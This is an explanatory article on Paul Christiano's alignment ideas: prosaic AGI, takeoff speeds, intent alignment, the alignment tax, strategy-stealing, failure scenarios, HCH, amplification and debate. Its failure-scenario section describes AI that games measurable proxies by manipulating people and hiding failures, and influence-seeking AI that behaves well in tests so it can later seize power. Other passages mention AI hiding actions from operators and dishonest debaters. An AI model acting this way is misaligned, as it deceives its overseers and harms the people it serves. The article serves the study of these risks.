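# Paul Christiano's ideas in AI alignment: the terms he introduced or popularised and the research that grew from them

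## Who is Paul Christiano, and how did he expect advanced AI to arrive?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want from them. He trained in learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can infer from data, and had begun significant work on alignment by 2013, according to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. Christiano later led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo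 Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He has since returned to ARC as its head. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and took a seat on its Safety and Security Committee.

Much of the vocabulary of alignment comes from Paul Christiano's blog posts and papers, and nearly all of it depends on his view of how advanced AI would arrive. Such AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is the next stage, when AI is much better than people at almost everything.

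Christiano's early worries centred on a training method called reinforcement learning. A program acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions which scored well become more likely. This works when a computer can calculate the score, as with points in a video game or profit in an account, but not for a goal such as "do what the owners would want", because nobody can write a formula for it. Christiano later clarified that this training finds a program that collects a lot of reward in situations like those it trained on, but that the program need not be trying to get reward.

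### Prosaic AI alignment

Christiano published the essay "Prosaic AI alignment" on 19 November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that people build by scaling up known methods, with no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, arguing that learning algorithms with a great deal of data and computing power had done surprisingly well over thirty years against approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could have put 10–20% on the same cluster of methods.

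If prosaic AGI came, Christiano expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning. His example of what could go wrong was an autonomous organisation, run by software instead of people and trained in this way to maximise profit. With powerful enough AI, it could beat human firms at making and selling cheap goods, and also at influencing government policy, manipulating people and extorting them. The shareholders might still do well for as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward, and the public might do well too while courts and police could restrain it. Christiano was concerned about the later period, when such organisations would be far more powerful than their owners or law enforcement. No one had a method for making them represent the shareholders' interests rather than a number that stood in for those interests.

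Christiano thought people could keep such systems under tight control for a while. But anyone who broke an agreement to deploy only handicapped AI would gain an economic advantage, and if the technology was powerful, a few defectors might overtake an honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably manage it, but with "a significant risk of trouble" that he was unwilling to accept.

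In the essay, Christiano argued that serious alignment work could start before AGI was closer and its design clearer, though many people supposed it had to wait. Prosaic AGI, by definition, would arrive without the sort of discovery that could change the problem. Its builders would learn which architecture worked and how to tune it, and they would have a real system to experiment on, which might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But more detail about architectures would not supply the missing idea, because the alignment proposals of 2016 were so undeveloped that nobody knew what code to write for them.

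Christiano gave a limit on how much the unknown details could matter. In the worst case, the right approach depends entirely on something not yet known, such as which of four equally likely architectures will win. A researcher who picks one and works on it now has a one in four chance of being right, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work at most fourfold. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely option, and Christiano thought there were few plausible large-scale designs.

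Alignment research could therefore start at once. Christiano added that it would be most valuable if AGI came soon, because others would have less time to do it. He roughly estimated that an hour of alignment research was worth ten times as much if AI arrived within fifteen years as if it arrived later. AI was also most likely to be prosaic if it arrived early. Even a quite different AGI would probably use many of the same techniques and inherit some of the same problems.

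The main opposition came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose best-known researcher is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some researchers there held that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence before anyone built AGI. Christiano replied that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every possible approach to it, and that MIRI's arguments were not nearly rigorous enough to support such a claim. He also argued that demonstrating infeasibility would be extremely valuable. It would mean that nobody could catch up on alignment after building AGI, so avoiding catastrophe would depend on coordination among developers, and it might persuade AI researchers to take such coordination seriously. This second reply holds even if MIRI was right, because someone would still have to study the problem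 closely to find out.

Ten years later, Ngo objects to the choice the essay offered. He thinks both Christiano and MIRI treated understanding intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. That left out a third option, which Ngo favours, in which companies build AGI from ordinary neural networks without understanding it, and researchers then use a deep theory of minds and agents to help align it. He thinks Christiano's framework implicitly excluded this option. The definition of prosaic AGI does not strictly exclude it, since a theorist who studies ordinary networks is still working on prosaic AGI, and ARC itself later took up mathematical work on such networks. But the essay did present the two programmes as opposing alternatives, and readers could easily conclude that only MIRI's involved theory.

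The phrase encouraged that conclusion because it is ambiguous. Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but others have taken it to mean practical, empirical alignment work on current models. Morgan S (2026), in an anniversary post titled *Prosaic AI alignment*, called the essay a foundational text for an increasingly empirical field and said that people may have forgotten its original arguments. Ten days later, Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, used the term in the second sense and contrasted it with "theoretical alignment". He doubts that prosaic methods will carry over to superintelligence, but supports them because he hopes they will keep AI systems trustworthy until those systems can help with the theory. By Christiano's definition, a method that failed on a superintelligence built from known techniques would have failed at prosaic alignment.

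### Slow takeoff

Whether researchers would get to practise on systems resembling AGI depended on how abruptly AGI arrived. Alignment researchers call the transition from AI of modest influence to AI of overwhelming influence the takeoff. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. In "Takeoff speeds", a post of February 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected a slow takeoff by this test, and also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

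An economy that doubles in *n* years grows at an average annual rate of 2^(1/*n*) − 1, which gives these figures:

| Time to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 16 years | 4.4% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The world economy normally grows by around 3% a year. A "slow" takeoff includes four years of growth averaging 19% a year, followed by even faster growth. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, a world that had just finished an eight-year doubling would double three more times in the next seven years and end up eight times as rich. Christiano warned in the post that the whole process would take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to cope unless they had prepared.

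The label "slow takeoff" has caused trouble ever since. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably hear a forecast of longer timelines, and that "smooth" and "sharp" would be better words. Christiano argued that slow takeoff means more change sooner. If weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence exists, AI has a large effect earlier than it would if little changed until the final breakthrough.

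He expected this because it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one. A somewhat worse AGI should therefore come before an excellent one, and it would have almost as large an impact. So AI that could raise output by, say, 50% in a year should come before AI that could double it, and he thought the gap was likely to be years. Most technologies have followed this pattern, and nuclear weapons were the biggest exception he could find.

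Christiano thought the best argument for a sudden arrival was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If a slightly worse AGI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the step to full AGI would be sudden. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or scientific ability, so the jump in those abilities was weak evidence about what happens when engineers work towards them directly. He made a similar argument about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI. He expected an AI that is fairly good at improving AI to come before one that is very good at it, so progress would already have sped up by the time the better one arrived.

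### Yudkowsky's reply and the olympiad bet

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the post line by line in a discussion with Christiano, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He rejected even Christiano's description of the fast view, in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until the moment when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system as the first one-year doubling, and he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it.

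He granted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have anything like 95% of the effect, or even 10%. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, and it was of little use to anyone. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. In some settings, a slight improvement brings a sudden jump in reward. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting. He replied to the point about chimpanzees that a fairly small number of genetic changes had opened up a huge range of new abilities, so designs with that property exist, and AI developers might find one whatever they were optimising for.

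Yudkowsky also argued that bureaucracy and regulation would keep weaker AI from noticeably raising world output. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. A self-driving car adds nothing to growth until regulators allow it on the road. He argued that world output tends to follow its existing trend, and would continue to do so until an AI appeared that could ignore these obstacles altogether.

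Christiano's short argument assumes that ability improves smoothly with technology and that economic effect grows smoothly with ability. Yudkowsky disputes both assumptions. His examples show that either can fail, but not how often, and on that question both men relied on historical analogies.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several things that Christiano's view made more likely than his own did, among them a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but the terms were awkward because Yudkowsky would have no practical way to collect if he won. They did record predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school pupils in which Christiano had competed in 2008. In Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he put the chance of an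 AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano gave under 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result. He had agreed in advance to credit Yudkowsky with one bit of evidence, the amount a forecaster receives for giving an event twice the probability that his rival did. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have received about an eighth of a bit. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explained that the medal was also weak evidence about AI's mathematical ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI could already solve, and the sixth, which both models missed, was much too hard for them.

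Christiano had said beforehand that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress in crowded fields is continuous, because so few people had invested in AI for theorem proving. Still, he wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He added that the changes would be smaller if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what later happened.

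### The two forecasts in 2026

Ngo harshly criticises much else in Christiano's record but credits him on both counts. Companies have come much closer to AGI by scaling up neural networks, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, as the 2016 essay said they might. Ngo writes that takeoff has been much slower than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Christiano seems to deserve the credit on prosaic AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the world Christiano now describes remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. Even the timing was not far outside what the essay had allowed for, which was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years if prosaic AGI was possible.

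Christiano's slow takeoff prediction is harder to judge, because the event that defines it has not happened. An economy growing at a little over 4% a year, which is fast for a rich country, takes about sixteen years to double. Ngo cites a figure of 39% for AI investment's share of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. That is a large effect for one technology, but the economy is still far from doubling in four years. Yudkowsky expected no surge in output, and none has come so far, but AI has improved step by step, as Christiano described.

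Christiano now expects advanced AI much sooner than he used to. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), dated 9 September, that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers would then improve the methods that produce them, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), of 16 November, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. The week before, he had told an audience in Toronto that AI might go from relatively moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine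 governments*.

That path would be a fast takeoff by his definition. Suppose superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 and world output doubles during 2028. For the takeoff to be slow, output must also have doubled over the four years from 2024 to 2027. If it grew by 3% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow by about 83% in 2027, far faster than it has ever grown.

The takeoff could still pass Christiano's test, because factories and power stations take time to build and output might lag well behind AI's abilities. It would pass if the world economy grew by 19% a year from 2028 to 2031 and doubled within a single year only after that. But Christiano proposed the test because he expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the strongest AI existed, and here the strongest AI would come first. When he and Yudkowsky discussed betting on growth in 2022, he suggested that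 Yudkowsky should win if it became clear that AI-driven AI research would reach a singularity before there was time for rapid growth. His one-in-three scenario looks very much like that. The other two-thirds of his probability leaves room for the slower course, and the feedback he describes could still build up smoothly, though too quickly to show up in economic growth in time.

In the September statement, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He gave an "all-things-considered risk of 4% over the next year" and 15% over three years. He called the numbers subjective and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable ones. In November, when Patel asked about AI taking over or disempowering humanity within six to twelve months, he answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the risk at significantly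 more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them significantly.

His words do not establish that his estimate rose from 4% to 10% in ten weeks, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% when measured by ratio, the natural way to compare small probabilities. By November he had clearly reached a view on policy. In the Toronto lectures he said that developers should probably slow down immediately, by not training bigger and smarter models, until they have the means to slow down later.

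## What did he mean by intent alignment, and how did he think humanity could lose control?

In Christiano's view, whether people keep control of advanced AI depends largely on what the AI is trying to do. He set out this idea in his April 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, where he defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He used "the alignment problem" to mean the task of building powerful AI that meets this condition.

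He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a harmful side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because Christiano's definition concerns only motives. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant mistakenly thought the employer wanted apples. An aligned AI would also try to judge when to ask, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be.

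Christiano acknowledged that an aligned AI might still make serious mistakes, such as building an unaligned AI by accident. But Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that separating motivation from competence isolated the most urgent problem. He argued that an AI that is trying to help will make errors but is much less likely to cause human extinction than one that is trying to do something else.

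### Objections to the definition

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, agreed that the separation was useful but thought it drew attention away from urgent problems. He was especially worried that well-meaning AI might corrupt human values. It could give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt, offer them entertainment they could not resist, or produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. All of these would count as failures of competence, and Christiano's essay had described the problems outside his definition as "much less urgent".

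Christiano withdrew that remark. He said it was bad to use a definition to settle research priorities implicitly, but he still wanted a name for the narrower problem so that people could work on it separately and compare its importance with that of other problems. Shah went further in defending the original priority. He expected a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their own values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Wei Dai replied that an AI cannot tell which actions are irreversible or high-impact without knowing a good deal about what people value. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation by other AI systems, but he thought that problem was further away, which may no longer be true if Christiano's 2026 forecasts are right.

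Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, thought intent alignment was ill-defined and too weak. She gave the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the program starts from bad assumptions about how people behave, it may infer a goal unrelated to what the person wants. Kosoy asked whether such a program is still trying to do what the person wants, and where to draw the line between misunderstanding someone's wishes and pursuing something unrelated. She also argued that an AI with good intentions and flawed reasoning could carry out a sophisticated plan that was catastrophic for its user, for example because it had wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

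Shah agreed that this could happen in theory but would find it surprising, especially if developers trained the AI to be corrigible, that is, to let people correct it. Kosoy replied that this seemed to concede her point, because it made corrigibility a condition beyond intent alignment. Christiano had largely anticipated her criticism of the definition. In his essay, he called it "extremely imprecise" and said that it was unclear how to apply words such as "motive" to an AI system, and that the meaning of "what the operator wants" was even less clear. He hoped that research would eventually produce a more precise concept.

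The meaning of "alignment" was also disputed. Christiano had first spoken of "the control problem", following Bostrom. In a 2017 email discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to "control" and suggested "alignment", which Christiano took to mean getting an AI to pursue what its operator intends. MIRI had wanted a neutral replacement for its older term "Friendly AI", and a page on Yudkowsky's website Arbital used "alignment" for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Christiano thought this definition was far too broad, because it would include work on AI ethics and even work that made AI more capable, provided the results were good. He also pointed out that a 2014 MIRI paper had used "aligned" for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to his own sense.

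People kept using "alignment" in both senses, so they needed a separate name for the narrow one. Christiano was using the term "intent alignment" by March 2019, and some researchers now call the broader sense "outcome alignment".

### The alignment tax

Even if developers learn to build an intent-aligned AI, they may not do so if an unaligned one is cheaper or works better. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of a 2019 talk, Christiano called this obstacle the alignment tax, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* gives the talk as the first recorded use of the phrase. Christiano popularised the idea but, according to the entry, attributed it to Yudkowsky.

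Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2017, in *aligning adds time*. He compared a project that cuts every corner with one that hurries but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned AI. If both have the same ideas and computing power, he expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He likened this to spacecraft software, where NASA has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

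The tax can consist of developers' time, computing power or lost performance, according to LessWrong's *alignment tax*. It ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the point where aligning a system makes it useless.

Suppose an unaligned system costs $10 million to build and an equally capable aligned one costs $11 million. The tax is $1 million, or 10%. If developers will pay only 5% extra for alignment, they will build the unaligned system. Technical researchers could solve this by finding a way to build the aligned system for $10.5 million. Alternatively, governments could require the aligned version, or developers could agree among themselves to pay the full $1 million. Christiano distinguished reducing the tax from paying it, and he aimed his own research at reducing it.

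The term soon acquired a narrower meaning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used it for the abilities a language model loses when developers train it to behave well, and reported no significant tax for larger models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used it in much the same way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They wanted to avoid a tax because it gives people an incentive to use unaligned models that are better at the same tasks.

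Researchers now routinely measure the alignment tax as a drop in benchmark scores. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested a setting that controls how strongly a model is aligned. When the setting was raised from 0 to 2, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.22 to 65.50 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 56.37 to 61.05 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The same change reduced Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score only from 57.01 to 54.74 and slightly improved its score on a test of general knowledge.

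Results like these make it hard to accept that safety training "inevitably" sacrifices general performance, which is how *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax. They fit better with *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, which treats the tax as a family of trade-offs to measure case by case. Researchers have also found ways to lower the tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they rewrote safety examples to resemble the model's own reasoning before training on them. With one set of examples, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than after ordinary training, and with another it was 21.2% better.

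These measurements cover only part of what Christiano meant. They leave out delay and development costs, and they don't show what it would take to align a system whose work people cannot check. Also, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests is not necessarily trying to do what its operator wants.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano wanted a low alignment tax because he expected aligned and unaligned AI to compete for influence. In September 2019 he published "The strategy-stealing assumption", a post about when people with aligned AI could compete successfully with unaligned AI.

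The name comes from the theory of games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would also always win. The two players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

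Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much. He meant flexible influence, which people can acquire now and decide how to use later, once they better understand what they want.

Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, Christiano imagined a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control the rest, divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each should expect to end up with the same share as the AI, and humanity should keep 99% of the influence over the future. A small amount of unaligned AI would then do little damage.

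A lasting alignment tax would undermine this conclusion. If the unaligned AI's resources grew by 20% a year and everyone else's by 10%, its share would rise from 1% to 50% in about 53 years.

Christiano discussed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that alignment might be too hard. If every powerful AI ends up making paperclips, building one helps people who want paperclips, but people who want anything else cannot copy that strategy.

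Other failures could occur even with aligned AI. People need food, air and a tolerable climate, so an AI that cares nothing for them could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague. People can also be persuaded, so if an aligned AI takes its goals from a particular person, an opponent can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with others, but few would want to live like that. Christiano's definition of alignment had set aside the manipulation that worried Wei Dai, but here it threatens the whole argument.

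People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If they devote only a tenth of their 99% to it while the AI devotes all of its 1%, the AI contributes about 9% of the total. Christiano thought an advantage of this kind would probably arise only once, and that the majority might be able to reclaim it through taxes.

One commenter on the post identified a more basic difficulty. An AI that respects its user's immediate wishes may have to pass up strategies the user cannot understand, while an unaligned AI has no such limit. Unless people can safely authorise plans they do not understand in detail, they cannot copy some of the best ones.

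### What failure looks like

In March 2019, six months before the strategy-stealing post, Christiano published *What failure looks like*, which described two catastrophes that might follow if researchers failed to solve intent alignment. He called them "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". He rejected the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He added that none of the concerns in the post were new.

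The whimper scenario begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning tries huge numbers of possibilities and keeps those that score well, so it helps much more with the first task than with the second.

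People would therefore give AI measurable stand-ins for what they cared about. Companies would use profit as a measure of their value to customers, and police forces would use reported crime and the public's sense of security. At first these measures would work fairly well. Eventually the easiest way to improve the numbers would be to manipulate customers or to suppress complaints and hide failures. People would notice some of this and correct the measures, but as the systems grew more complex they would need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI would also be trained on measurable goals.

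This is a failure of strategy-stealing, and it can happen even if nobody builds a hostile AI. For example, a company might want more profit and a charity might want voters to understand public affairs, with equal budgets and access to the same AI. The company can have the AI test a million plans by how much profit each one makes. The charity has no reliable way to score its plans, so it can't copy the company's method, and it loses influence year after year.

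Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and educated people would disagree about whether AI was any worse than corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2021), he compared humanity to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions that never have any effect, and who can't find out why or whom to hold responsible. He saw this as the default outcome because he did not expect people to resist very hard. If they did, he thought violent conflict might result.

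The bang starts in training, which searches through many possible ways for an AI to think and keeps those that perform well. Some of these may produce a system that wants influence for its own sake. If that system understands its situation, it will perform well in training to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen, but many goals would lead an AI to seek influence, and only a narrow range match what its developers intended. Testing might not help, since such a system would have a strong reason to pass the tests, and rewarding AI that seems trustworthy also rewards AI that is good at appearing trustworthy.

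For a long time, such systems would be useful and well behaved. There might be isolated failures, such as an automated company that took its money and ran. But if people fixed every small failure promptly, they might never get a medium-sized warning. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. All the influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from their position after a collapse than from continued cooperation. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off the first failures, which would strain other systems and cause more failures. Christiano also described a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out.

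He expected the two processes to overlap, with the whimper giving way to the bang if influence-seeking systems had become established. The whimper is harder to detect because AI would be improving the figures that people would naturally check, whereas researchers can at least look for the influence-seeking motives that the bang depends on.

### Gradual disempowerment

Since 2025 most discussion of slow loss of control has called it "gradual disempowerment", after the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This is very close to Christiano's whimper, but it is less clear how much they owe to him. In their conclusion, they say they are generalising earlier work by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) and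 by Brinkmann and colleagues (2023).

They also explain why institutions have served people at all. Companies have needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some power over them even when laws and elections worked badly. Once AI can do the work, that dependence weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil states. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another, since people with less money also have less political influence.

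Kulveit and colleagues differ from Christiano most on intent alignment. His whimper scenario results from a failure to solve it, whereas they think that aligning each AI with its operator would not be enough. A company's AI might do exactly what the company wants while the company gradually stops needing people. If they are right, Wei Dai's complaint about the narrow definition is stronger, because the definition leaves out an important way of losing control.

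*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument and a related one by Kasirzadeh, objecting that in such scenarios AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a serious criticism, because AI development depends on investors, chip factories, electricity and political consent. Mass unemployment or unrest could disrupt any of these, and voters who were losing their livelihoods might demand a halt while they still had the power to impose one. Christiano's 2019 post partly answers this by arguing that countries that slow down lose ground to those that do not. That answer requires at least one major power to keep going, so it would fail if the disruption were worldwide or if the leading countries agreed to stop together.

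## How did HCH lead to amplification, debate and RLHF, and did that work help?

In the whimper scenario, people train AI on goals they can measure because they cannot judge its work on the goals they care about. In much of his technical research, Christiano tried to improve that judgement by having other AIs help the human supervisor. Researchers now call this problem scalable oversight.

### HCH

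In a January 2016 blog post, Christiano imagined a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he could use the machine too. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. He thought it was the best way yet to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

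Any real version of the tree has to stop at some depth. Suppose Hugh splits his question into three parts and gives each to a copy of himself, and each copy does the same, down to four levels below him. The tree then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 copies of Hugh, counting the one at the top. If each works for ten minutes, the answer draws on about 20 hours of thought, though no copy has seen more than a small part of the problem. Four more levels would bring the total to 9,841 copies and about 1,640 hours.

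This original version is now called weak HCH because each copy only receives a question and returns an answer. In strong HCH, which Christiano described in a later post, Hugh can keep talking to the same copy, and messages can contain pointers to other copies. A pointer lets him pass on work that is too long for him to read.

HCH is only useful if people can solve hard problems in small pieces. The nonprofit Ought spent several years testing this assumption, which it called factored cognition. In one experiment, human participants judged claims about film reviews, and each person saw only one step of the argument. Such experiments test how capable HCH would be, not whether it would do what Hugh wanted. The alignment researcher Joe Collman has questioned whether it would, because a copy of Hugh who cared about the world might decide that a cure for cancer was more important than the question,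 and send that back instead.

### Iterated amplification

Nobody can hire 121 copies of one person for every question, so Christiano proposed training an AI to approximate the tree. The method, iterated amplification, repeats two steps:

1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current AI, by giving them parts of each question and combining their answers. This is the amplification step.
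2. Developers train a new AI to produce by itself what the person and the helpers produced together. This is called distillation, and the new AI then replaces the helpers.

Suppose the first AI imitates one person working alone. A person with three such helpers does the work of a tree of four people, and the next AI learns to imitate that. Further rounds give trees of 13, 40 and 121 people, so four rounds are enough for the example above. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned in a similar way. It searched for better moves than its neural network suggested, trained the network to predict the search results, and then searched again with the improved network.

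For the final AI to be aligned, both steps must preserve alignment every time. A person working with aligned helpers must form an aligned team, and training must pass on the team's behaviour without giving the new AI some other motive. Christiano hoped the second condition would hold because the team is always more capable than the AI it supervises. The method must also produce AI about as capable as ordinary training does, or developers will face an alignment tax. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification on algorithmic problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. The system learned to solve them without being shown correct answers to the full problems. However, a simple program stood in for the person, so the experiment did not test whether the process preserves human judgement.

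Yudkowsky objected that the scheme hides the hard part of alignment in the interactions between the parts, and Ngo broadly accepts this criticism in *What just happened?*. For example, a hall of clerks could carry out a computer program by hand, each doing a harmless sum, even if every clerk would oppose the program if they understood it. The people in an HCH tree could refuse to divide questions in ways they do not understand, but that might leave them unable to solve the hardest problems. Christiano had noticed this tension in 2016, when he wrote that a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests.

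### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, and the next year he, Christiano and Amodei published *AI safety via debate*. In their proposal, two AIs defend opposing answers, a person decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Debate can be understood as a way to use the same tree while following only one path through it. If one AI gives a false answer, its opponent points to the sub-question where the mistake lies, and so on down the tree. In a tree with four levels below the top, the judge considers only five questions instead of 121. "AI safety via debate" (2018) proved that, in an idealised model with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory,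 however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check.

Irving and his colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that guessed the digit from a few pixels. Two other programs saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% with six chosen in debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The judge could see each revealed pixel for itself, but most real arguments contain claims that a judge has to take on trust.

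Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling the same year. He had worked with Christiano on the first RLHF paper. In his scheme, people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge and then use those assistants to judge harder ones. Someone who wants a new computer chip, for example, might use one assistant to estimate its speed and another to look for security flaws. Ngo considers the three proposals "maybe-probably-equivalent" and says alignment researchers discussed Christiano's by far the most.

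Beth Barnes ran debates between people at OpenAI, and in 2020 she and Christiano described a serious weakness of the method, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument for a false claim in which every step looks plausible. One step must be wrong, but neither side knows which. If the argument has a hundred steps and the honest debater has to pick one to attack, the chance of finding the mistake is 1%. The judge cannot simply reject all long arguments, because some true claims have no short argument for them.

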